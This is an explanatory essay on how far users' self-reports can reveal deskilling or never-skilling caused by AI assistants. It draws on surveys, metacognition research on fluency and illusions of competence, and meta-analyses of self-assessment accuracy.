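# How far user self-reports can be trusted as signals of AI-caused deskilling

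## What would a user have to know to report deskilling correctly?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had, caused by relying on a tool. AI assistants now draft letters, write code and suggest diagnoses, and researchers, employers and AI companies want to know whether users are losing the ability to do such work themselves. The direct way to find out is to test people without the assistant, but asking them is much easier. Their answers are self-reports, meaning anything users say about their own ability, learning, effort or use of the tool, including ratings. Whether these answers can replace the test depends on exactly what users were asked and what they were in a position to know.

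A related problem is never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability because a tool did the work that would have built it. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, discussed deskilling, never-skilling and "mis-skilling", the adoption of errors or bias from an AI. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan alone has been deskilled, while a trainee who never learned to read one, because software always marked the tumour first, is a case of never-skilling. *AI In Dental Education* places never-skilling in the training years and deskilling among experienced clinicians, which is roughly right. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven, and a doctor with decades of practice may have little grasp of one particular condition. The same person can therefore lose one skill and fail to form another, and a single answer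 about "my skills" will mix the two.

Never-skilling is probably harder to notice than deskilling. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) conjecture that when people never had a skill, assessments that assume they once did will not show deterioration. Trainees presumably don't notice it either, because they have no memory of a lost ability to compare with.

Both problems differ from cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a task's mental work to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a chatbot asked to summarise a contract. Deskilling is a possible result of offloading. In one family of accounts in *Ontological deskilling*, clinicians who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that maintained their skill, and the skill weakens. Maier (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, points out that offloading is not harmful in itself and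 that much depends on what the user hands over. In an example from Tsim and colleagues, a trainee doctor who has mastered the formatting of discharge summaries loses nothing by delegating it, but could lose skill by delegating the clinical reasoning inside them.

The literature does not use "deskilling" consistently. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, the word means that clinicians get fewer opportunities to exercise a skill, whether or not the skill has faded. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, uses it to mean a lack of intention in choosing which tasks to give to AI. A user who says "AI has deskilled me" could be right in either sense and still do as well as before on every test.

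### Who asks, and why

Employers have a practical reason to ask, because they can no longer judge a person's ability as well from the finished work. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) describes a survey of 9,684 workers by Use.AI, a company that sells access to language models. It found that 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it, and 19% said such work had contributed to a promotion.

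Pollsters ask the question more directly and get mixed answers. SurveyMonkey (2026), polling workers with the broadcaster CNBC, found that 45% of those who use AI say it has improved their critical thinking, rising to 60% among daily users. Bramwell, in *Nearly Half of Gen Z Workers*, reports a survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders for the software company GoTo, in which 39% felt that overreliance on AI was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent. The results do not strictly contradict each other, since the questions and samples differ, but a manager could come away with opposite impressions depending on which survey they read.

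Some of the most quoted figures are managers' impressions of other people, not self-reports, and need to be checked separately. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey by General Assembly, a training company, in which 52% of 510 human-resources and training leaders said AI use was degrading skills such as communication and collaboration. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of just over 70 senior executives, half of whom said critical skills were eroding in their organisations.

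AI developers have also asked their users. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited its users to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 33% mentioned learning as a benefit and 17% mentioned cognitive atrophy as a harm. Of those who mentioned learning, 91% spoke from experience, compared with 46% of those who mentioned atrophy. But the 46% combines self-reports with reports about other people, because Anthropic counted what people had observed in others as experience. Teachers were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have witnessed atrophy, presumably in their students. Anthropic also notes that its respondents were active users who had already found the product worth keeping, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns.

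The questions a company leaves out also matter. The 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for the company's own staff, cover time spent, output, productivity and the share of work that nobody would have done without Claude, but not what staff can still do on their own.

Asking users is appealing because it is quick and cheap. Economists have been drawn to surveys of job-training participants for the same reason, since a proper evaluation is slow and expensive. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, quote a colleague's remark that thousands of programmes will never be able to afford a high-quality evaluation, though many can and do survey their participants. If the answers accurately measured a programme's effects, surveys would save a great deal of time and money.

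### Three judgments

A worker who says of an AI tool, "I'd be lost without it," could be judging the quality of the work she produces with it, what she could produce alone, or how it has affected her skills. She could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. The user can at least look at the finished work, but it is an imperfect guide to her own ability. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, observes that without AI, output closely tracks competence, so a novice's essay usually reads like one. With an assistant, the novice can hand in something that looks like an expert's work, because the system supplies part of the competence.

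Unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task without AI. Someone who always has the assistant open can only predict this. People who regularly start tasks on their own have more evidence to judge from. In SurveyMonkey's poll, 58% of AI users said they try to figure things out before turning to AI.

Much of what people discuss as evidence of deskilling is of this second kind. In the Use.AI survey, 35% of workers said they would struggle with parts of their current job without AI, and 64% had used it to complete work they could not have done alone. Workers can belong to both groups without having lost any skill, as would a marketing manager who never learned to program and now has a chatbot write her database queries. The junior recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* who feared they could not do parts of the job without AI are in a similar position. They may have lost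 the ability, they may never have developed it because AI was already doing those tasks, or they may be new to the work.

The remaining judgment concerns the change in unaided performance that the AI has caused. This is the one that deskilling and never-skilling are about, and it is a causal claim. Suppose a person has used an assistant for a year. Write *U*(AI) for her unaided test score today, *U*(before) for her score a year ago, and *U*(no AI) for the score she would have today had she spent the year without the assistant. Then:

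effect of the AI = *U*(AI) − *U*(no AI)

What she can hope to notice is a different quantity, the change since last year:

*U*(AI) − *U*(before) = effect of the AI + [*U*(no AI) − *U*(before)]

The term in brackets is everything that would have happened without AI, including practice, forgetting, a new job and getting older. Suppose a junior programmer scores 60 on a debugging test, works for a year with an assistant, and then scores 62 without it. If she had spent that year fixing her own bugs, she would have scored 70. When she reports that she has improved slightly, she is right about the change in her score (+2) but wrong about the assistant's effect on it (−8). This shortfall is never-skilling, and she could not detect it from her own experience.

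Suppose two accountants' skill scores each drop from 80 to 70. One moved into management and would have dropped to 70 with or without AI. The other would have stayed at 80 had he kept doing the work himself. Only the second is a case of deskilling by AI, but both may remember being quicker at the work and blame the software. To report correctly, each would have to know what their score would have been without AI, which neither has observed.

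To report deskilling correctly, a user would need to know her present skill level without the AI, her earlier level, and the level she would have reached had she not used it. She can find out the first by working without the assistant. She usually has to reconstruct the second from memory. She never observes the third, however honest and attentive she is. An experiment can estimate the effect of AI use by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and then testing everyone unaided, but it gives the average effect for the group, not the effect on any one person.

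Evidence from outside AI suggests that people are often poor at guessing the missing comparison. Smith and colleagues draw the same distinction between rating your satisfaction with a programme, which is an absolute judgment of quality, and saying what the programme did for you, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. They checked participants' answers about what the programme did for them against estimated impacts in three American labour-market programmes. In two of them, they found essentially no relationship. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First programme, they found a modest positive one, mostly among older participants, and they suspect that the wording of the question helped.

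In an earlier paper on one of these programmes, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found, however, that participants' answers did vary with how intensive the service had been, how well they were doing afterwards, and how their situation had changed since before the programme. These are reasonable clues to the programme's effect, but none of them is the effect itself. An AI user could easily make the same mistake by judging from how much she uses the tool, how good her work now looks, or whether she feels sharper than last year. She could also mistake the ease of working with an assistant for skill. This is only an analogy, because job training differs from using a chatbot, and the participants were judging its effect on their working lives rather than on a test score.

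Students are a closer parallel. In *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?*, Bowman proposes that reporting a present attribute is a different task from reporting how it has changed. Among more than 3,000 first-year students, self-reported gains had small or virtually zero correlations with the gains found by repeated measurement. In *Can College Students Accurately Assess What Affects Their Learning and Development?*, Bowman and Seifert (2011) examined the causes of change as well, and found students "fairly inaccurate" about how contact with teachers and peers had affected their own development.

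### What counts as accurate

"Inaccurate" can mean several things, and a self-report may fail in one way while succeeding in another.

The bias of a set of self-reports is the average amount by which they exceed or fall short of the measured result. Relative accuracy is how well the reports rank people, or changes, in the same order as the measured result. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. A set of reports can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other. Here are the changes in unaided score that the AI caused in five invented users, along with two sets of reports they might give.

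| User | True change | Inflated reports | Scrambled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| E | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The inflated reports are 3 points too high on average, and no user reports any loss, but they still rank the five users perfectly, with a correlation of 1. The scrambled reports have the right average, so their bias is zero, but their correlation with the truth is also zero.

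Whether self-reports can be trusted depends on what they are used for. If a company wants to offer retraining to whoever has lost the most skill, the inflated reports are good enough, because user A, who has lost the most, still gave the lowest answer. Using the scrambled reports, the company would pick B and D, and D has lost nothing. If the company instead wants to know whether its staff as a whole are losing skill, the scrambled reports give the right answer, while the inflated ones make it look as if everything is going very well.

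Headline percentages are especially vulnerable to bias. Three of the five users have actually declined. In the inflated set, 0% report a decline, even though the set ranks the users perfectly. In the scrambled set, the correct 60% do, but they include D and not A. A figure such as GoTo's 39% is a count of this kind, and it could change a lot if people judged themselves only modestly more or less generously.

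The example is also easier than real life because it gives each person's true effect. Researchers have to estimate that effect, and Smith and colleagues needed large experiments and a lot of econometrics to get impact estimates that varied between individuals or subgroups.

Another measure, metacognitive sensitivity, compares answers within one person. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual statistic is the area under the curve, which is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose someone gives two right answers, with confidence of 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers, with confidence of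 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the area is 0.75.

Sensitivity is distinct from calibration. Koch's example of calibration is someone who reports 70% confidence and is right about 70% of the time. The person in our example averages 67.5% confidence but gets only half her answers right, so she is overconfident by 17.5 points. If she added 10 points to every rating, her overconfidence would grow to 27.5 points, but the area would stay at 0.75 and she would still know which answers to double-check. Sensitivity is therefore useful for judging work done with or without the AI, where a person gives many answers. When users report the AI's effect on any one skill, each has a single change to report and no right and wrong answers to sort, so only bias and relative accuracy apply.

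## Why can easy work feel like growing skill?

A user who answers a survey question about whether AI has made her less able cannot observe the skill she would have had without it. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades, mostly by having people memorise pairs of words. A participant studies a pair such as "lamp – light", then estimates how likely she is to recall "light" later when she sees only "lamp". Psychologists call this estimate a judgment of learning. They then test her on the whole list and compare her estimates with what she recalled.

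In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) argued that people infer from cues how much they have learned, which he called the cue-utilization approach. On his account, people cannot directly read the strength of the memory trace that studying leaves.

Koriat distinguishes three kinds of cues. Intrinsic cues belong to the material. For example, two related words look easier to remember than two unrelated ones. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of learning, such as how often someone studied a pair, for how long and with what technique. Mnemonic cues are the learner's own experiences while working, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how familiar it seemed. People can reason about the first two kinds ("I saw this twice, so I should remember it"). Mnemonic cues mostly work without deliberate reasoning, by making whatever comes easily feel known.

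Psychologists call this ease fluency. Relying on it is usually sensible because, as *Easy comes, easy goes* (Koriat, 2008) notes, answers that come to mind faster are more likely to be correct. A driver who finds a route without thinking about it probably knows the way.

However, the judgment is accurate only to the extent that the cue predicts performance on the later test. Koriat describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but their judgments had favoured the related ones. Direct access to the strength of a memory could still produce some errors, because recall also depends on other things, but it is harder to reconcile with errors that tend to run in one direction. In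 Koriat's own four experiments, item difficulty affected judgments and recall about equally, while repetition and longer study affected judgments less than they affected recall.

People therefore seem to make too little allowance for the conditions in which they learned something, and having an AI assistant open is one of those conditions. If the pattern carries over, a user will notice that a task is hard, but when she judges her own skill, she won't allow enough for the help she had. This is an inference from experiments with word lists, where people failed to account for extra study, not outside help.

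### Judging with the answer in view

People see the question and answer together when they study, but only the question when they are tested. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) examined how this mismatch affects people's judgments of their own learning, using word pairs whose association is much stronger in one direction than the other. For example, 72% of people give "cats" as their first response to "kittens", but only 2% respond to "cats" with "kittens".

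Twenty students studied 48 word pairs for five seconds each. In twelve pairs the first word strongly suggested the second ("kittens – cats"), in twelve it did so only weakly ("cats – kittens"), and in the other 24 the words were unrelated. After each pair disappeared, the students estimated their chance of recalling the second word from the first.

| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
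|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Weak direction | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students barely distinguished the two directions, although they recalled 18.5 percentage points fewer of the weak-direction pairs. When both words are on the screen, "cats" and "kittens" are obviously connected whichever comes first. At the test, "cats" could bring many other words to mind, and the student has to find the right one.

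Seeing the answer made the students overconfident when it brought out a connection that the question alone would rarely have suggested, but their predictions for the strong direction were almost exactly right. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence an illusion of competence, a feeling of mastery produced by conditions that will be absent when the skill is needed.

Koriat and Bjork also cite an experiment by Kelley and Jacoby that is closer to what AI users do. People predicted quite well how hard an anagram would be for others when they had just solved it themselves, but much less well when the solution was in front of them. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer before trying the problem has the same difficulty, because she never finds out how hard the problem is to solve.

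Koriat, Bjork and two colleagues also told some participants to expect a word-recall test immediately, others after a day and others after a week. All three groups predicted the same level of recall. Those expecting a week's delay predicted that they would recall over 50% of the words but recalled less than 20%. They apparently judged from how well they knew the words at that moment and made no allowance for forgetting. Skills also tend to fade when people stop using them, so a professional who judges hers by how her work is going today could overlook how much they have faded after a year of disuse.

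These numbers are weak evidence of how large anyone's AI-related bias is. The three experiments in the 2005 paper had between 16 and 24 participants, who memorised single words for a test soon afterwards. Koriat and Bjork point out that overconfidence shows up mainly when people judge one item at a time. Overconfidence shrinks, and sometimes turns into underconfidence, when people estimate their score for a whole list. A survey question such as "Is AI eroding your skills?" is much more like the whole-list estimate.

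### Smooth practice and lasting learning

Performance is what a person can do during practice, and learning is what they can still do later without its supports. Bjork observed in earlier work that people take their current performance as evidence of learning even when it depends on temporary conditions. A pianist who plays the same four bars twenty times in a row will sound good by the end. She may conclude that she has learned them, and then stumble over them the next morning.

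Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve later performance. Standard examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. They work by making the learner do what she will later have to do alone. Difficulty alone doesn't help. In one experiment, students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who watched the unclear lecturer predicted they would remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

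In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested whether useful difficulty misleads students in real classrooms about how much they are learning. They randomly divided 149 students in Harvard's introductory physics courses into two groups for two class meetings. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids, so every student experienced both methods.

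Both kinds of class used the same handouts, slides and worked solutions. In the lectures, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the solution. At the end, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials.

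Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the 68th percentile, but they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A university that chose between the two teaching methods by asking these students would have picked the worse one.

Fluency is a plausible explanation. Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective rated their feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher, and once the researchers took this into account, the type of class no longer made a difference to that feeling. They treat the question about the instructor as a measure of fluency, and further interviews gave some support for this. I find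 this the weakest part of the case, though, because the question came from the same short survey as the feeling of learning, and students who liked the class probably gave high marks on both.

 The test also came straight after class, so it shows that students learned more that day and not that they remembered more months later.

Results from other classrooms are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared existing classes rather than running an experiment, and found a pattern similar to the Harvard one: 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) used a design much like Harvard's with 146 medical students and found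 that perceived learning and test scores rose together. After interactive sessions, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test than after passive ones, and their sense of how much they had learned was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

The interactive sessions were probably less of a struggle for the medical students than for the physics students. The medical students had a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question and had already done team-based learning in their first year, whereas the physics students were working on problems they did not know how to solve. Even so, the medical students' sense of how much they had learned did not closely match how much they had learned. Among those with above-median grades, the interactive format raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations but test scores by 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

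### Explanations and search engines

Much of the work people hand to AI is explaining things, and people overrate their ability to explain even without a computer. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes the illusion of explanatory depth as the belief that we understand things in more detail than we do. Keil and Leonid Rozenblit identified it in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower.

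People corrected themselves after trying to explain something, perhaps because writing the explanation showed them the gaps in it. That may not be the only reason, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, and researchers have not settled how it works. A user who always asks the chatbot for the explanation doesn't get the correction that comes from trying to explain.

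Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested whether searching the internet makes the illusion worse. Across nine experiments, people who had looked up explanations online, for questions such as why cloudy nights are warmer, later gave higher ratings of their ability to explain unrelated topics. But Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the researchers did not measure how well people could explain anything. The experiments therefore show that searching raised confidence, but not that the confidence was misplaced.

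*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) helps to fill this gap with eight experiments involving 1,917 people. In one that The Psychologist describes, people who had used Google for a first test predicted that they would do better on a second, unaided test than people who had not used it, but they did no better. They misjudged their unaided performance after a single session with a search engine.

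Ward also tested slower searches. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, when results took 25 seconds to appear, Google users were no more confident in their knowledge than people who had not used Google, and they no longer predicted a better score on the next test. The speed of normal searches may itself have led people to overestimate their knowledge. PsyPost's explanation is that the wait gave people time to search their own memories and find nothing there. If that is right, a slower chatbot would help only if users spent the wait trying to answer.

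Later work partly supports this account. In four experiments reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Reading good explanations therefore can't account for the whole effect.

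The evidence that this overconfidence spreads to unrelated topics is weaker. In a two-phase experiment with 184 people, those with internet access overestimated how well they answered the questions they were working on, but access in the first phase did not inflate their judgments of unrelated questions in the second.

The extra overconfidence can also be small. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, then scored the explanations on a similar scale. People overestimated themselves by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it before answering, and by 0.55 and 0.25 afterward. The differences between the two conditions were less than a fifth of a standard deviation and statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

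Participants' judgments became more accurate when Mattes and Pieschl showed them the scoring scheme, so some of the apparent overconfidence may have been a disagreement about what counts as a good explanation. The scheme always came in the second half, so practice could also have helped, although comparing separate groups in one of the samples gave similar results. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation covering nine experiments, concludes that the effect of searching depends on which cues are available during the search. This fits the mixed results better than the idea that the internet always makes people overconfident.

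### What an AI assistant changes

An AI assistant changes several of these cues at once. The junior programmer from the earlier example, who spends a year fixing bugs with an assistant, pastes in an error message and a few seconds later has a working fix and a clear explanation of it.

She can see the finished fix when she judges how well she understands the bug, just as the students could see "kittens" when they made their judgments. Many fixes look obvious once someone has found them. On her own, she would have only the error message, which could have a dozen causes.

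Because the explanation is easy to follow, she may think she could have produced it herself. She also spends little effort. Students in the physics classes seem to have taken struggle as a sign that they were not learning, so removing the struggle should make her feel that she is learning more, even if working through the bug is what would have taught her.

She also sees fewer of her own errors. Working alone, she would try a fix, watch it fail and learn something about the limits of her ability. If the assistant supplies a correct fix first, she never makes the failed attempt, so nothing contradicts her impression that she is good at debugging.

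Finally, it is hard to say how much of the fix is her own work, since she described the problem, rejected one suggestion and changed two lines of another. A search engine sends people to a page that someone else wrote, but an assistant can work directly in her code, which may make its work easier to mistake for her own. A conversation with a chatbot could also have the opposite effect, by reminding her that the answer came from elsewhere.

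A user can overrate her present ability and still be right about how it has changed. If she overrated herself by ten points both last year and this year, she would get the difference right. But if she worked alone last year and with an assistant this year, the assistance may inflate only the later rating. She would then see an improvement that never happened, and would probably credit the assistant with it.

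Researchers have tested the outcome of this process with AI by comparing learners' judgments after AI practice with their unaided scores. The individual steps are mostly inferred. The evidence that a visible answer, a fluent explanation or a fast result misleads people comes from studies of word pairs, lectures and search engines, and the points about missing errors and unclear authorship are even more speculative. The last step, from an inflated judgment of present skill to a false report of improvement, follows if the earlier ones hold, but the experiments above did not follow anyone for a year.

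The wider literature on AI and cognition is of limited help. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on the harms of digital technology, only 21 of them about AI. Its searches ended in August 2025, so it missed later work. The AI papers relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which cannot be used to check their own accuracy.

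### When judgments should be accurate, or too low

The cue-utilization approach predicts that AI users will judge their skill accurately when the cues they have while working resemble those they will have when working alone. A programmer who tries every bug herself before opening the assistant, for example, sees how far she gets without it. In *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, Koriat and Bjork found that experience of being tested reduced the bias in their word-pair task, as did delaying the judgment. Users should also remain fairly good at ranking tasks by difficulty, because the ranking depends on the material, which people judge well. Someone who overrates her debugging in general may still know that she finds memory leaks harder than typing errors.

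People underrate themselves in some conditions. In the first experiment of their 2005 paper, Koriat and Bjork found that students recalled more of the strongly associated pairs than they had predicted. Koriat found that repeated practice with the same list made people increasingly underconfident, even as they got better at telling which items they would recall.

Two kinds of AI user might therefore report less skill than they have. A student whose AI tutor requires her to attempt each problem before it helps may, like the physics students, learn more than she would from ready-made answers but feel that she has learned less. A writer who goes back to drafting alone after months with an AI assistant may find the work slow and conclude that she has lost skill. She may be right, or drafting may always have taken her this long and she may just be used to working faster with the assistant. To find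 out, she would have to compare what she writes alone now with what she wrote before she used the assistant.

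## How well do people judge their own skills when no AI is involved?

People misjudged their abilities long before chatbots existed, so AI is not necessarily the cause when its users do the same. Researchers in psychology, medicine and management have compared self-ratings with measured performance in thousands of studies, which show how much error to expect without AI.

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance. All 22 correlations were positive, and all but one lay between 0.09 and 0.39.

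A correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance means that, of two people picked at random, the one who rates herself higher is also the better performer about 59% of the time, assuming that ratings and scores both follow a bell curve. If self-ratings were unrelated to performance, the figure would be 50%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for some of the abilities that Zell and Krizan covered.

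| Ability | Meta-analyses | Average correlation | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign languages | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Work skills | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Reading nonverbal cues | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |

Tests also measure skill imperfectly, which explains some of the mismatch between self-ratings and test scores. In the ten meta-analyses that gave figures with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation between the two from 0.27 to 0.35, which is still modest.

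Doctors seem to do no better than other people. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) covers 20 comparisons between clinicians' self-ratings and an outside measure. Thirteen showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In one of these, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint and were then graded on a simulated knee. The more confident ones tended to do slightly worse (correlation −0.25).

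The count of 13 out of 20 makes doctors look worse at judging their own knowledge and skills than the correlations do. Davis and colleagues thought the studies too varied to average, so they sorted them by whether they found a positive association. Some of the studies were small. One of the 13 tested 67 New Zealand general practitioners and found correlations of about 0.2 between self-rated and tested knowledge, too weak to be statistically significant in a group of that size. The table shows a similar correlation of 0.22 for medical skills, based on research on medical students.

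Self-ratings may also reflect something other than ability. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, pooled studies in which students and trainees rated their own knowledge. The ratings correlated most strongly with motivation (0.59 on average) and satisfaction, and only moderately with learning (0.34). Nearly a third of the evaluation studies they examined had treated such ratings as evidence of learning. A company that asks staff how much they have learned from an AI assistant could make the same mistake, because the answers may mostly reflect how much staff like using it.

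In *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, a commentary on this work, Armstrong and Fukami suggest that effective learning is painful, so people may think they have learned less when they have learned more. The Harvard physics classes fit that idea, but across 166 studies and 41,237 learners, the average correlation between self-assessment and learning was positive, so a negative relationship can't be the usual pattern.

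### What makes self-ratings more accurate

People rate their specific abilities more accurately than their general ones. In Zell and Krizan's comparison, ratings of a specific ability correlated with performance at 0.28, and general ratings at 0.18. A basketball player knows roughly how often her free throws go in, but she can rate her "athleticism" highly by thinking only of the sports she is good at. An AI user who is asked "Are your skills getting worse?" can likewise choose which skills to think about.

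The correlation was also higher for familiar tasks (0.32) than for unfamiliar ones (0.26), and higher for simple tasks (0.32) than for highly complex ones (0.20). Each comparison rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Complex work is also harder to score, which would lower the correlation even if people judged themselves equally well. Even so, much of the work people now give to AI, such as writing reports or designing software, is complex, and self-ratings are probably less reliable for that work than for a simple skill like typing speed.

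*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) found that people estimated their own intelligence more accurately when the question clearly specified a comparison group.

Feedback is probably one reason language learners judge themselves so well. Someone who orders coffee in Italian soon finds out whether the waiter understood. People rarely get such feedback on nonverbal skills. For example, they seldom learn whether someone they suspected of lying really was. The 0.63 for languages may be too high, though. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* reports a correlation of 0.47 across 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants. The correlation varied with whether learners had explicit criteria for judging themselves and whether they had been trained in self-assessment.

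People judge their performance on a test only slightly better after taking it than before. Their self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.29 afterwards and 0.27 beforehand. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how they experience the test, so that someone who thinks she is good at logic finds a logic test easier than an equally able person who thinks she is bad at it. An AI user who spends a day working without the assistant may therefore learn little about her ability unless she finds out which parts of her work were wrong.

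In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by a language model. Without AI help, participants chose the text they thought was human-written and said how confident they were. One group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the other got their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. The group without immediate feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

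But feedback doesn't necessarily remove bias. In the knee-injection study, a training course made clinicians' confidence match their performance more closely, but they remained overconfident. Sitzmann and colleagues found that even when learners practised rating themselves and received feedback on their ratings, the ratings were still more strongly related to motivation than to learning.

### Are the least skilled the least aware?

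These correlations measure relative accuracy, not bias. Zell and Krizan think overrating is probably more common than underrating, though both occur.

Justin Kruger and David Dunning made the best-known claim about who overrates themselves. In their 1999 experiments on humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best performers slightly underrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same skill to do a task well and to recognise when it has been done well, so someone who doesn't know a grammar rule can't see when they have broken it.

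Critics replied that regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. The bottom quarter of a group averages about the 12.5th percentile, which is 37.5 points below the middle. If self-ratings are spread as widely as scores and correlate with them at 0.29, the bottom quarter will rate themselves, on average, 0.29 × 37.5 ≈ 11 points below the middle, at the 39th percentile, and the top quarter will rate themselves at the 61st.

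Now suppose that everyone also adds 15 points because most people think they are better than average. The bottom quarter puts itself at the 54th percentile, an overestimate of about 42 points. The top quarter puts itself at the 76th, an underestimate of about 12. This looks a lot like Kruger and Dunning's result, although nothing in the example makes weak performers worse at judging themselves.

In a 2021 reply to this objection, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the original tests of verbal and logical reasoning with more than 3,000 participants and found the same pattern, according to *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). A statistical artefact would also show up in a large sample, so their comparison of two mathematical models is more relevant. In one, everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer is right, and in the other, weaker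 performers are worse at it. The second fitted the data better.

In *The role of cognitive ability in self-efficacy and self-assessed test performance*, people took a video-based test of customer-service judgment and estimated how well they had done. Their estimates were strongly related to their scores if they had high cognitive ability, but unrelated if they had low ability. Two of the studies Davis and colleagues reviewed also found that trainee doctors judged themselves less accurately where they performed badly.

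Weaker performers are probably somewhat worse at judging themselves, but Kruger and Dunning's famous graph exaggerates the difference. AI seems to change this pattern, since Fernandes and colleagues found that it disappeared among people using ChatGPT. If Kruger and Dunning's explanation is right, people could also fail to notice their own deskilling. For example, a programmer who forgot how to spot a security flaw wouldn't notice the flaws she missed. This is conjecture, however, because Kruger and Dunning compared people of different skill levels, not people losing a skill. Someone who was once an expert may remember enough to know that she is slipping.

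### Judging change

The studies so far mostly asked people how good they are now. Deskilling is a change in skill, and people judge change less accurately than their current level. According to Armstrong and Fukami, Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-ratings were more closely related to learning when people rated their current knowledge than when they rated how much they had gained.

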